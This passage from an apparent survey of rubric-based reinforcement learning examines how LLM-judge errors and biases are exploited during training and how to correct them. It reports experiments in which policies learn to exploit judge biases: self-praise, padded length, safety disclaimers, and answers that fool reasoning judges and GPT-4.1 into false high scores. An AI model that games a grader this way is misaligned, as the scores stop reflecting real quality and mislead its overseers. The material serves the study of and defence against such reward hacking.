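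One factor is how easily the policy can produce the feature. When Wang and colleagues directly asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the particular words in 100% of cases, the friendly tone in 98.7%, self-praise in 95% and the three-part format in 66%. Once exploitation had begun, the share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps in every run except the one with the format. In that run, the share took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, and a larger bonus didn't speed it up. This supports the idea that a bias is less dangerous if the policy has trouble triggering it, but a more capable policy might learn the format faster.

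### What the bonus did to the policy's abilities

Wang and colleagues also tested the trained models without the bonus. They used IFBench, an instruction-following test, for models trained on VerInstruct, and HealthBench for those trained on HealthBench.

| Training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Rubric rewards without a bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
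| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for three-part format | 27.3 | not exploited |
| Bonus for friendly tone | not exploited | 43.2 |

All three models that exploited a bonus on VerInstruct ended up scoring lower than the untrained model, as did the model rewarded for self-praise on HealthBench. The HealthBench models rewarded for a friendly tone and for particular words improved on the untrained model by only 0.4 and 1.6 points, respectively, compared with 4.6 points for training without a bonus. Self-praise took the longest to appear in both datasets and did the most harm, so how soon a behavior appeared was a poor predictor of how much harm it did.

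A general benchmark can miss such losses. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole answers, the VerInstruct model trained to praise itself scored 10.5, and the model trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may favor some of the same features.

The experiments show what can happen when a grader is strongly biased, but they probably overstate how fast it happens. A bonus of 0.5 is half of a perfect rubric score. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 favored its own HealthBench answers by 0.046 on the same scale. Even the smallest CHERRL bonus, 0.3, is more than six times as large.

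CHERRL's bonus also differs from a wrong verdict because it goes to every response with the feature, even a perfect one, so the incentive never disappears. A judge that wrongly credits a criterion can add points only if the response fails that criterion, so the false credit shrinks as the policy improves. Each run used one small policy and one bias, while a real judge has several weaker biases that may reinforce or offset one another.

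### Errors among the highest-scoring responses

Where an error falls on the scoring scale also matters, because the optimal policy gives exponentially more weight to high scores. Zhang and colleagues, in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out how much, for a training reward that ranks some responses in the wrong order. They assume that true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 before training, and that the wrong scores have the same distribution as the right ones. Let $q(u)$ be the true quality of a response that receives score $u$. The average true quality after training, $\bar q$, is then a weighted average:

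$$\bar q=\int_0^1 w(u)\,q(u)\,du,\qquad w(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

The weight $w(u)$ grows exponentially with the score, so errors at high scores have the most effect. The table applies the formula to a reward that reverses the order of either the worst or the best half of responses. Average quality before training is 0.50. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from its starting point.

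| KL penalty $\beta$ | Correct order | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Reversing the ranking of the worst half of responses does almost no harm, because the trained policy rarely writes such responses. Reversing the ranking of the best half does much more harm, which grows as the policy moves further from its starting point. Zhang and colleagues also find that a reward that correctly ranks only the best 10% of responses soon comes close to the ideal result.

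Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already published scaling laws in 2023 for the pattern in the last column, where further optimization lowers true quality. They studied reward models trained on preferences and used a strong model in place of human judgment, so they could measure "true" quality throughout. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the usual plot of such results, which shows the scores of different reward models against KL divergence from the starting model. The curves cover both PPO and best-of-N sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one.

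The formula from Zhang and colleagues assumes that a response's score depends only on its true quality, so two equally good responses always get the same score. A judge that gives credit for the word "cautious" breaks this assumption, so the formula doesn't cover its errors. But the exponential weighting still applies to them, as the bicarbonate example shows. At a $\beta$ of 0.05, training multiplies the probability of response A, which deserves 1.00, by a factor about 200 times larger than the factor for B, which deserves 0.73. If the judge wrongly credits B with the explanation, the two factors become equal. If it makes the same mistake on D, the vague answer with no figures, D's score rises only from 0.07 to 0.33, and the factor for A is still about 600,000 times larger.

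Zhang and colleagues refined the rubrics but kept the same judge, GPT-4.1-mini. Another model compared pairs of very good responses and added criteria for the differences it found. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on medical prompts and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of a stronger model. Qwen won 21.7% of the comparisons after training with the original rubrics and 34.4% after training with rubrics refined on several varied pairs. In longer runs with the original rubrics, performance peaked early and then fell rapidly. The refined rubrics delayed the decline.

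These gains come from reducing specification error, so they don't show how much a more accurate judge would help. They do suggest testing one on pairs of stronger responses. The original rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences on only 40.3% of those pairs, partly because ties counted as wrong, compared with 66.2% of pairs of weaker responses. Refining the rubrics raised agreement on the stronger pairs to 47.9%.

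## Training against real judges: what was measured

In the previous section's experiments, researchers built a known error into the grading, so they could see when a policy exploited it. A real judge has many weaknesses, and nobody has a list of them. To measure their effect, researchers need verdicts they trust more than the judge's on the policy's answers throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues collected such verdicts in the most detail. They found that a growing share of the new credit a weak judge gave was for criteria that the answers didn't meet. A much better judge largely prevented this, but the trained model's answers still got worse in ways that the rubrics didn't measure.

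### Four runs with two judges

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. In each field they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and one with GPT-OSS-120B, and kept the other training settings the same. The medical set has 12,519 training prompts and the science set has 19,806. Each prompt has its own rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. Every 25 updates, they collected the model's answers to 300 test prompts. Both the training judge and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded these answers. The reference reward counts a criterion as met only if all three panel models grade it as met.

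They chose the two judges after testing several candidates on the untrained model's answers to 1,000 prompts per field. The table compares five of these candidates with the panel's majority verdict.

| Judge | Medicine: agreement | False positives | False negatives | J | Science: agreement | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 0.84 | 93.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.84 |
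| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 0.82 | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 7.7% | 1.4% | 0.84 | 90.4% | 8.4% | 1.2% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.63 | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | 0.44 | 67.5% | 31.0% | 1.5% | 0.51 |

As before, the false positives and false negatives are shares of all verdicts, and the values of J assume that the answers truly met 30% of the criteria. Under that assumption, GPT-4o-mini has a false positive rate of 28% and a false negative rate of 15% in science, compared with about 15% and 23% in medicine. J doesn't depend much on the assumption. If the answers had met 40% of the medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini's J would be 0.66 instead of 0.63.

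If all of GPT-4o-mini's errors were random, a J of about 0.6 would slow training and, with a KL penalty, lower the final result, but it would not make the policy worse while the training reward kept rising.

### Measuring wrong credit

To find out what the policy learns from the judge's errors, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at credit that is new since the previous checkpoint. Their exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the panel rejects:

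$$E_t=\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}\,U_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}}$$

Here $w_{ik}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for prompt $i$. $N_{ik}$ is 1 if the training judge marks the criterion as met at checkpoint $t$ but not at the previous one. $U_{ik}$ is 1 if all three panel members mark the criterion as not met.

Suppose that at one checkpoint the judge gives the policy's bicarbonate answer credit only for the formula, and at the next it also gives credit for the dose (5 points) and the explanation (4 points). If the panel accepts the dose but unanimously rejects the explanation, 4 of the 9 new points are wrong and the rate is 44%. If even one panel member accepts the explanation, the rate is zero. The measure therefore resolves disagreements within the panel in the judge's favor, but the panel also makes mistakes.

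The table gives the measured rates. For comparison, the middle column shows the share of all the judge's credit that was wrong before training, estimated from the error table.

| Training judge and field | Wrong share of all credit before training | Wrong share of new credit during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 31% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 44% | rose from 63% to 75% |
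| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 15% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 17% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude from the lower two rows that a stronger judge reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. The middle column suggests that a flat rate slightly above 15% may instead be ordinary grading error. A judge with fixed error rates wrongly credits some criteria at every checkpoint, even if the policy learns nothing from the judge's errors. Newly credited criteria also tend to be borderline, because the judge has already credited those that the policy clearly meets. The two columns use different prompts and slightly different definitions of a wrong verdict, so the comparison is rough.

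The rising rates under GPT-4o-mini are better evidence of exploitation, but they too could have another cause. The policy may be running out of real improvements to make. Suppose that between two checkpoints early in training, it gains 100 points of deserved credit and 64 points of wrong credit, so the wrong share is 39%. If it later gains only 34 deserved points and the same 64 wrong ones, the wrong share is 65%. The rate has risen as much as it did in medicine, although the policy gains no more wrong credit than before.

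### What happened to the reference reward

Comparing the training reward with the reference reward helps distinguish between these explanations. The table shows the reference reward for the two runs with GPT-4o-mini and the HealthBench scores for both medical runs. GPT-4.1 graded the answers to 1,000 HealthBench prompts using the prompts' own rubrics, so these scores don't depend on the training judge or the panel.

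| Update | Reference reward, medicine, GPT-4o-mini | Reference reward, science, GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.302 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.330 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.353 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.357 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.353 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

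Under GPT-4o-mini, the reference reward stopped rising around update 250 in both fields, so the end of real improvement probably explains part of the increase in the exploitation rate. But the training reward kept rising and was highest at or near the last checkpoint, while the reference reward in medicine fell by about 0.02. If the judge had the same fixed error rates for every criterion, the two rewards would rise and fall together, apart from chance. Either the judge made more false positives on the policy's later answers, or the policy gave up criteria that the judge grades badly for ones that it credits more reliably. Either way, the judge's errors changed what the policy learned.

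The HealthBench scores support this. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the score peaked at update 200 and then declined. Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at 25% of the earlier gain, but the scores in the table give 19%. With GPT-OSS-120B, the score kept rising until update 350 and then stayed almost level.

The weak judge was still useful. At the end of the run, the medical reference reward was almost 50% higher than before training, and the HealthBench gain was about 62% of the gain with the strong judge. Stopping at update 200 would have raised that to about 77% of the strong judge's final gain, but the training reward was still rising, so it gave no reason to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that is computed from the policy's own probabilities and would not need a panel.

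The model stopped improving even though it could write most of the required content. When the researchers put the rubric in the prompt, the untrained model earned a reference reward of 0.75 in medicine, about twice the highest reward that training achieved without the rubric. During training, the model didn't know which content each rubric required.

The result also held when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o-mini medical run on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger models reached higher reference rewards, but the share of new credit that was wrong again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Each configuration had only one training run, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the rise itself is unlikely to be due to chance because it appeared at all three model sizes.

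### Three kinds of wrong credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge newly credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the judge's and the panel's reasons and described in one sentence what the judge had failed to check. The researchers grouped these descriptions into three types, and a smaller model sorted the cases by type. The examples below illustrate the types using the bicarbonate question.

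| Type | Share | Example of wrong credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | The answer recommends 150 mEq but doesn't say over how many hours |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The answer gives 150 mEq out of 780, and the judge infers the explanation |
| Accepting something related but different | 29.4% | The answer says "with caution", and the judge accepts this as a warning about overcorrection |

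In most cases of the first type, the criterion has two requirements and the answer meets only one. These cases make up 32.9% of the total, although the judges' instructions were to check every requirement and mark the criterion as unmet if any was missing. Peng and colleagues likewise found that judges often accepted partial evidence when grading research reports. This pattern supports splitting compound criteria.

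GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of basic limits in how models check rubrics. The sorting method may also contribute to the similarity. GPT-5.4, which sorted the errors, was on the panel whose verdicts defined them. It was instructed to explain why the judge had failed, and had no way to report that the judge was right and the panel was wrong.

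In the arithmetic experiments, policies learned one trick, such as writing "python", and used it everywhere. Here the proportions of error types stayed stable, so the policy seems to have earned the credit by writing more text that came close to meeting criteria. Its medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 2.8 times with GPT-OSS-120B, and a longer answer has more passages that a lenient judge might accept. Nobody has tested this explanation by shortening the answers and grading them again.

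### When the rubric is the problem

A better judge can only fix errors in applying the rubric. To look for faults in the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the final model from the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged the answers with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

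On 432 prompts, a majority of the panel picked a winner both with and without the rubric. On 304 of these (70%), the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it. The same models judged both times, so a weak judge can't explain the reversal.

Without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts.

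| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Training with the better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, still reduced the decline in the overall rating by more than half in medicine and about four-fifths in science. Across the four runs, the rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The panel preferred the trained model when it used the rubric, which shows that much of the remaining decline is specification error. Some of it comes from GPT-OSS-120B's own mistakes.

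Training with GPT-OSS-120B raised the HealthBench score by almost half. But when the panel compared HealthBench answers without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 57% of prompts, excluding ties. A higher score on a second rubric is good evidence that the policy hasn't merely learned one judge's errors, but weaker evidence that the answers are better, because the second rubric may leave out the same things as the first.

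### Why the answers may have got worse

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly list what an answer should contain and rarely what it should avoid. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the weight, and those that require correctness or forbid something made up 8.6%.

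| Criterion rewards | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Respect for a constraint | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Correctness of the answer | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

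Disclaimers improved most. They accounted for about a fifth of the total weighted gain, although they carry only a twelfth of the weight. They are easy to add, since one sentence advising the user to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer. But the judges who didn't see the rubric rated the trained model's answers slightly less safe.

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When checkpoints were compared on the same prompt, longer answers met more of the presence criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but length had almost no correlation with the other criteria. Answers that met more presence criteria also tended to contain more incorrect claims (0.20), though not a higher share of incorrect claims (−0.01). The policy seems to have made more mistakes because it made more claims, rather than because each claim was more likely to be wrong.

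All of this evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't train a policy on rubrics with more weight on correctness or conciseness, which would be the direct test. They point out that the decline was smaller on HealthBench, where presence criteria hold only 76.1% of the weight. That weighting can't explain the smaller fall in the ratings, because the same policy, trained on the same rubrics, wrote both sets of answers, and these judges never saw the HealthBench rubrics. A more likely reason is that the policy's HealthBench answers grew less, to 1.7 times their original length.

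The judges without a rubric also had instructions that favor short answers. Conciseness and relevance were two of the five qualities they rated before giving an overall mark. The scale for factual correctness counts errors rather than their share of claims, so an answer with twice as many claims and the same error rate gets a lower mark. Under the instructions, a long list with several errors should also score below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. These standards are reasonable for medical advice, but so are others, and a reader who wants a thorough answer might prefer the trained model.

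Other known biases may have worked in the opposite direction, since several judges favor long and heavily formatted answers when the content is equal. The experiment shows that strong judges reach opposite conclusions with and without these rubrics, and that the trained model's answers became much longer. No physicians compared the two models' answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse patients or doctors would find the trained model's answers.

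### Judges with the same agreement score

Mahmoud and colleagues compared only two training judges, while Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*. They first measured each judge's agreement with human experts on 940 criteria, then used each judge to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts. Their training method, RuscaRL, shows the model part of the rubric as it writes answers early in training, then gradually removes it. GPT-4.1 graded the trained models' answers to 500 HealthBench prompts that weren't in the training data and to questions from LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark.

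| Training judge | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med | Judge's kappa with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.4 | 48.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.3 | 56.6 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 48.9 | 60.9 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.6 | 65.0 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.4 | 65.3 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 56.6 | 65.8 | 0.80 |

Two judges both have a kappa of 0.74, but the models trained with them differ by 7.7 points on HealthBench. Raising kappa from 0.74 to 0.80 brought no further gain on HealthBench. With 940 criteria, the margin of error on each kappa is at least 0.04, so the test can't reliably rank the top four judges, though it clearly separates them from the weakest one. Even the weakest judge, which is the same model as the untrained policy, produced about two-thirds of the best gain.

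The difference between the two judges with equal kappa may come from the kind of errors they make, which kappa doesn't show. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B was far more lenient than GPT-OSS-120B. But Zhou and colleagues don't report whether their judges' errors were too lenient or too strict, and they graded each criterion in a separate call, which may have reduced the leniency. The difference could also vary between training runs.

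Grading took 18 seconds per update with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, compared with 60 seconds with Qwen3-32B. Training with the faster judge gave a result 7.5 points lower, a loss of nearly a quarter of the gain achieved with Qwen3-32B, though Zhou and colleagues call it slight.

They also damaged the rubrics on purpose while keeping Qwen3-32B as the judge, so the effects of judge error and specification error can be compared. Deleting half of the criteria lowered the HealthBench score from 56.4 to 48.1, and adding vague criteria lowered it to 49.8. Using the cheaper judge with intact rubrics gave 48.9. In this setup, a somewhat worse judge lowered the score about as much as deleting half of the criteria.

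When Zhou and colleagues reversed the sign of every rubric weight, so that training penalized good content, the model's HealthBench score fell to 8.2. Its score on MedQA, a multiple-choice test of medical knowledge, barely changed, from 61.8 before training to 61.5 after. Training with correct rubrics raised the MedQA score only to 63.5. Rubric training seems to have changed the content of the model's answers far more than its medical knowledge, so a multiple-choice test could miss both the benefits of good grading and the harm from bad grading.

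Other studies also find that a judge's accuracy is only loosely related to the quality of the policy it trains. Gupta and Joshi describe a study on tasks with reference answers, in which judges with at most 81% accuracy made the policy worse and judges with at least 92% made it better. Those thresholds don't carry over to rubrics, since GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on only 76% of science criteria and the reference reward still rose. Gupta and Joshi also cite a checklist judge that trained better policies than specialized reward models did, although it was less accurate on a standard benchmark.

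### Grading the results with a second judge

A simpler check on a training run is to have a different judge grade the final model. Rao and Callison-Burch tried this after training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on prompts from AdvancedIF, a set of instruction-following tasks with an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria each. Gemini 3 Flash graded answers during training, at a total cost of about $12 for 50 updates. On 81 validation prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, a gain of 0.039. When GPT-5.4-mini graded new answers from the model before and after training, the gain was 0.023, which is too small to distinguish from chance with so few prompts.

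The difference between the two gains may not all come from exploiting Gemini's errors. Rao and Callison-Burch picked the best of ten checkpoints using the same 81 prompts, which tends to select a checkpoint that was partly lucky, so its score would probably fall on new answers even with the same judge. They note that the second judge graded newly written answers, so the test can't separate the effect of the judge from chance differences between the answers. Having both judges grade the same answers would remove that problem, and using a separate set of prompts would remove the effect of choosing the checkpoint.

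Rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. In this run, the validation answers became 33% shorter, while the number with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30. Much of the improvement was in style, phrasing and format. For these criteria, extra text may earn no credit and can break an instruction, whereas each additional fact earns credit under a medical rubric.

A second judge is useful only if the policy hasn't learned to mislead it too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this with overall scores from 0 to 9 rather than rubric verdicts. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the most trusted judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. Some of these smaller judges reasoned before scoring and others scored immediately, but both kinds agreed with GPT-OSS-120B to a similar degree on a fixed set of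 answers.

Judges that reasoned and judges that didn't had very different effects on the policies. With judges that didn't reason, the training reward kept rising while the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave the policies began to fall. Giving these judges rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B didn't solve the problem. With judges that reasoned, the policies earned very high scores from GPT-OSS-120B as well, on both training and test prompts. By the usual standard of comparing a training reward with a more trusted one, the runs with reasoning judges were a success.

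When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the policies had earned those scores by misleading the judge rather than answering well. The same approach worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that GPT-4.1 grades, a policy based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers had added instructions to the judging prompt to guard against such answers.

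One reason may be that the reasoning judges were trained on GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning and could have acquired its weaknesses along with its standards. Judges that reasoned without this training were much less effective. Shared training can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4.1 was also misled.

The finding matters for the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, whose strong judge was also GPT-OSS-120B. Their training and reference rewards stayed close together, which could mean that the judge was accurate or that the reference panel shared its mistakes. Shared mistakes are less likely because the panel has three models from different developers. Mahmoud and colleagues also used a KL penalty, which Liu and colleagues left out. But both rewards came from language models, and in the study by Liu and colleagues, people had to read the answers to discover that a trusted judge's high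 score was false.

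## Ways to reduce, correct or detect grading error during training

Clearly worded criteria, separate grading calls and a stronger judge all reduce grading error, but none eliminates it. During training, developers can correct the updates for the judge's known error rates, combine several judges, or occasionally use a more trusted judge. They can also change how they combine verdicts into a reward, penalize tricks they have already noticed, and watch for signs that the policy has stopped improving. Which of these helps depends on the kind of error. Researchers have tested several of them only on problems with an answer key, so judging how well they would work with rubrics requires some inference.

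### Correcting for known error rates

Random errors shrink the average difference in reward between good and bad responses to J times what it would be without errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed two ways to undo this for a single yes-or-no reward.

Their backward correction adjusts the reward itself. Let $g$ be the true verdict, $\tilde g$ the judge's verdict, $f$ the false positive rate and $n$ the false negative rate. The judge's average verdict is $f+Jg$, so the corrected verdict

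$$\hat g=\frac{\tilde g-f}{J}$$

equals the true one on average. With $f$ = 0.1 and $n$ = 0.3, J is 0.6, so "met" counts as 1.5 instead of 1 and "not met" as −0.17 instead of 0. The correction needs both error rates. It also magnifies noise, because dividing by a J of 0.2 would put the two verdicts five times as far apart.

The forward correction leaves the verdicts alone and changes how much each response counts in the update. It needs only the false negative rate. Weights of $n$ for accepted responses and $n-1$ for rejected ones have the required effect:

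$$\text{good response: } (1-n)\,n+n\,(n-1)=0\qquad \text{bad response: } f\,n+(1-f)(n-1)=-J$$

On average, good responses then have no effect on the update, which pushes the policy away from bad responses. This is the right direction whenever J is positive. The false positive rate affects only the strength of the push. Cai and colleagues found the forward correction more stable when noise was high.

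One method estimates the false negative rate during training by using a small language model to recheck about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers and rejects 600, and the model overturns 10 of the 60 rejections it rechecks. At that rate, about 100 of the 600 rejections were wrong. If all 400 accepted answers are right, there are about 500 right answers in total, and the false negative rate is about 100/500, or 20%.

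Gupta and Joshi note that both corrections have to be applied after GRPO standardizes the rewards within a group. Each correction replaces the rewards 1 and 0 with two other fixed numbers, and standardizing those numbers would produce the same advantages as standardizing the original rewards. Applying the correction afterward does change the update, but Egashira and colleagues describe the effect as essentially a change in learning rate.

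The backward correction could have more effect with a rubric. If each criterion has its own J, correcting the verdicts separately changes the relative weights of the criteria, and standardizing the total doesn't cancel this change. In the earlier example, where hard-to-check correctness lost influence to easily checked completeness, the correction would restore their intended weights. It would require labels for each type of criterion, and nobody appears to have tried it in rubric training.

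Gupta and Joshi found that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when a checker wrongly rejected certain answer formats. With the natural errors of real checkers, the gains over an uncorrected rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimated the error rates of learned reward models on labeled examples and gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics.

The forward correction failed in a test by Zhu and Kang (2026), which Gupta and Joshi also describe. Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model tended to give. Training on these labels lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The correction didn't help even when it used the true error rates, and the only thing that did was rechecking the labels.

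An average error rate doesn't show how errors differ between questions. Suppose a question's reference answer is wrong and matches a mistake the model often makes. The checker rejects every right answer and accepts that mistake, so the false negative rate for that question is 1 and J is negative. The correction multiplies the update by the same positive factor on every question, so the update on this one still points toward the mistake. A judge that misread the bicarbonate rubric and credited 780 mEq instead of 150 would cause the same problem. No published work tests either correction against a false positive that the model can exploit.

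### Combining judges

A second judge can reveal errors that an average error rate hides, provided the two judges make different mistakes. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used pairs of judges to produce the training reward in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Gunjal and colleagues' medical and science prompts for 100 updates, with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, so the experiment doesn't test separate verdicts on each criterion.

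They first compared five judges used alone, then a plain average of two judges' scores, and then their own method, RaRE. It changes the average in two ways:

1. **Confidence.** A judge that answers "4" may have considered "3" almost as likely. RaRE reads the probability the judge gave to each score from 1 to 5 and computes the expected score $E$ and the variance. The judge's weight is $c=1/(1+\text{variance})$, and the reward is the weighted average of the judges' expected scores, divided by 5.
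2. **Disagreement.** If the two judges' scores differ by more than 30% of the scale, or 1.2 points, RaRE replaces the response's reward with the average of the undisputed responses in its group. The advantage is then zero, so the policy learns nothing from that response.

The table shows HealthBench scores, out of 100, on 3,931 English prompts. The untrained model scored 25.7. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, but it was also one of the training judges, so the researchers had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, regrade many of them.

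| Training judge | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.2 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average without disputed responses | 34.7 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weights only | 33.0 | – |
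| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, both changes (RaRE) | 36.4 | 35.5 |

The plain average did worse than DeepSeek alone. Averaging two judges halves a bias that only one of them has, but doesn't reduce a bias they share. The policy can still exploit a halved bias. In the earlier example with a KL penalty of 0.02, halving the false credit to 0.05 would still let the feature spread from 5% to 39% of responses.

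Dropping disputed responses can remove more of the bias. One ethics question asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother, and the rubric required the answer to say they may not. A response that said they may got 4.99 out of 5 from GPT-4o-mini and 1.96 from a DeepSeek model. Averaging would have given it a middling score, but RaRE dropped it. In four further runs with these two judges, the method dropped about a quarter of all responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher score in 99.6% of those cases. The disagreements therefore mostly reflect one judge's leniency, a systematic error. But dropping a response also means it isn't penalized, even when one judge has correctly found a dangerous mistake in it.

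Liu, Harrington and colleagues call this filter the most important part of RaRE, but their results don't all support that. When GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and DeepSeek only identified disputed responses, the score rose by just 0.3 points. With GLM-5.3-Flash as the grader, the filtered average of Gemini and DeepSeek fell below DeepSeek alone.

The results also vary erratically with the share of responses dropped. On 1,000 HealthBench prompts, training on the average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's grades gave a score of 31.4 with no responses dropped, 27.3 with 2% dropped, 33.0 with 5% dropped and 30.1 with 9% dropped. Dropping slightly more responses is unlikely to hurt, then help, then hurt again, so differences between training runs probably explain much of the variation. The reported confidence intervals account only for the choice of prompts. RaRE's lead over the best single judge,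 2.3 to 2.5 points, is smaller than some of these changes. On GPQA Diamond, which is scored with an answer key instead of a grader, RaRE got 41.2% over five training runs and the best single judge got 40.6%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

Grading one run with two judges cost $4.46, compared with $18.42 with GPT-4o as the only judge, and the policy trained on GPT-4o's grades scored lower. Scoring a batch took 2.1 seconds instead of 1.0 because the two judges ran one after the other.

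Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests, since nine leading models together are worth only about two independent votes. Statistical methods can account for the correlations between judges when combining their verdicts. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, such methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and a panel of independent judges. In another, they beat majority voting on most benchmarks. Neither study used the combined verdicts in training.

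### Weighting criteria by what they reveal

Verdicts on different criteria can also serve as a check on one another. If a judge's verdicts on one criterion bear no relation to its verdicts on the rest, that criterion may deserve less influence on the reward. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, developed this idea into a method called Rubric Response Theory (RRT), borrowing from the statistics of school tests. A test-taker's ability explains which questions they get right, and here a response's quality $z$ explains which criteria it meets:

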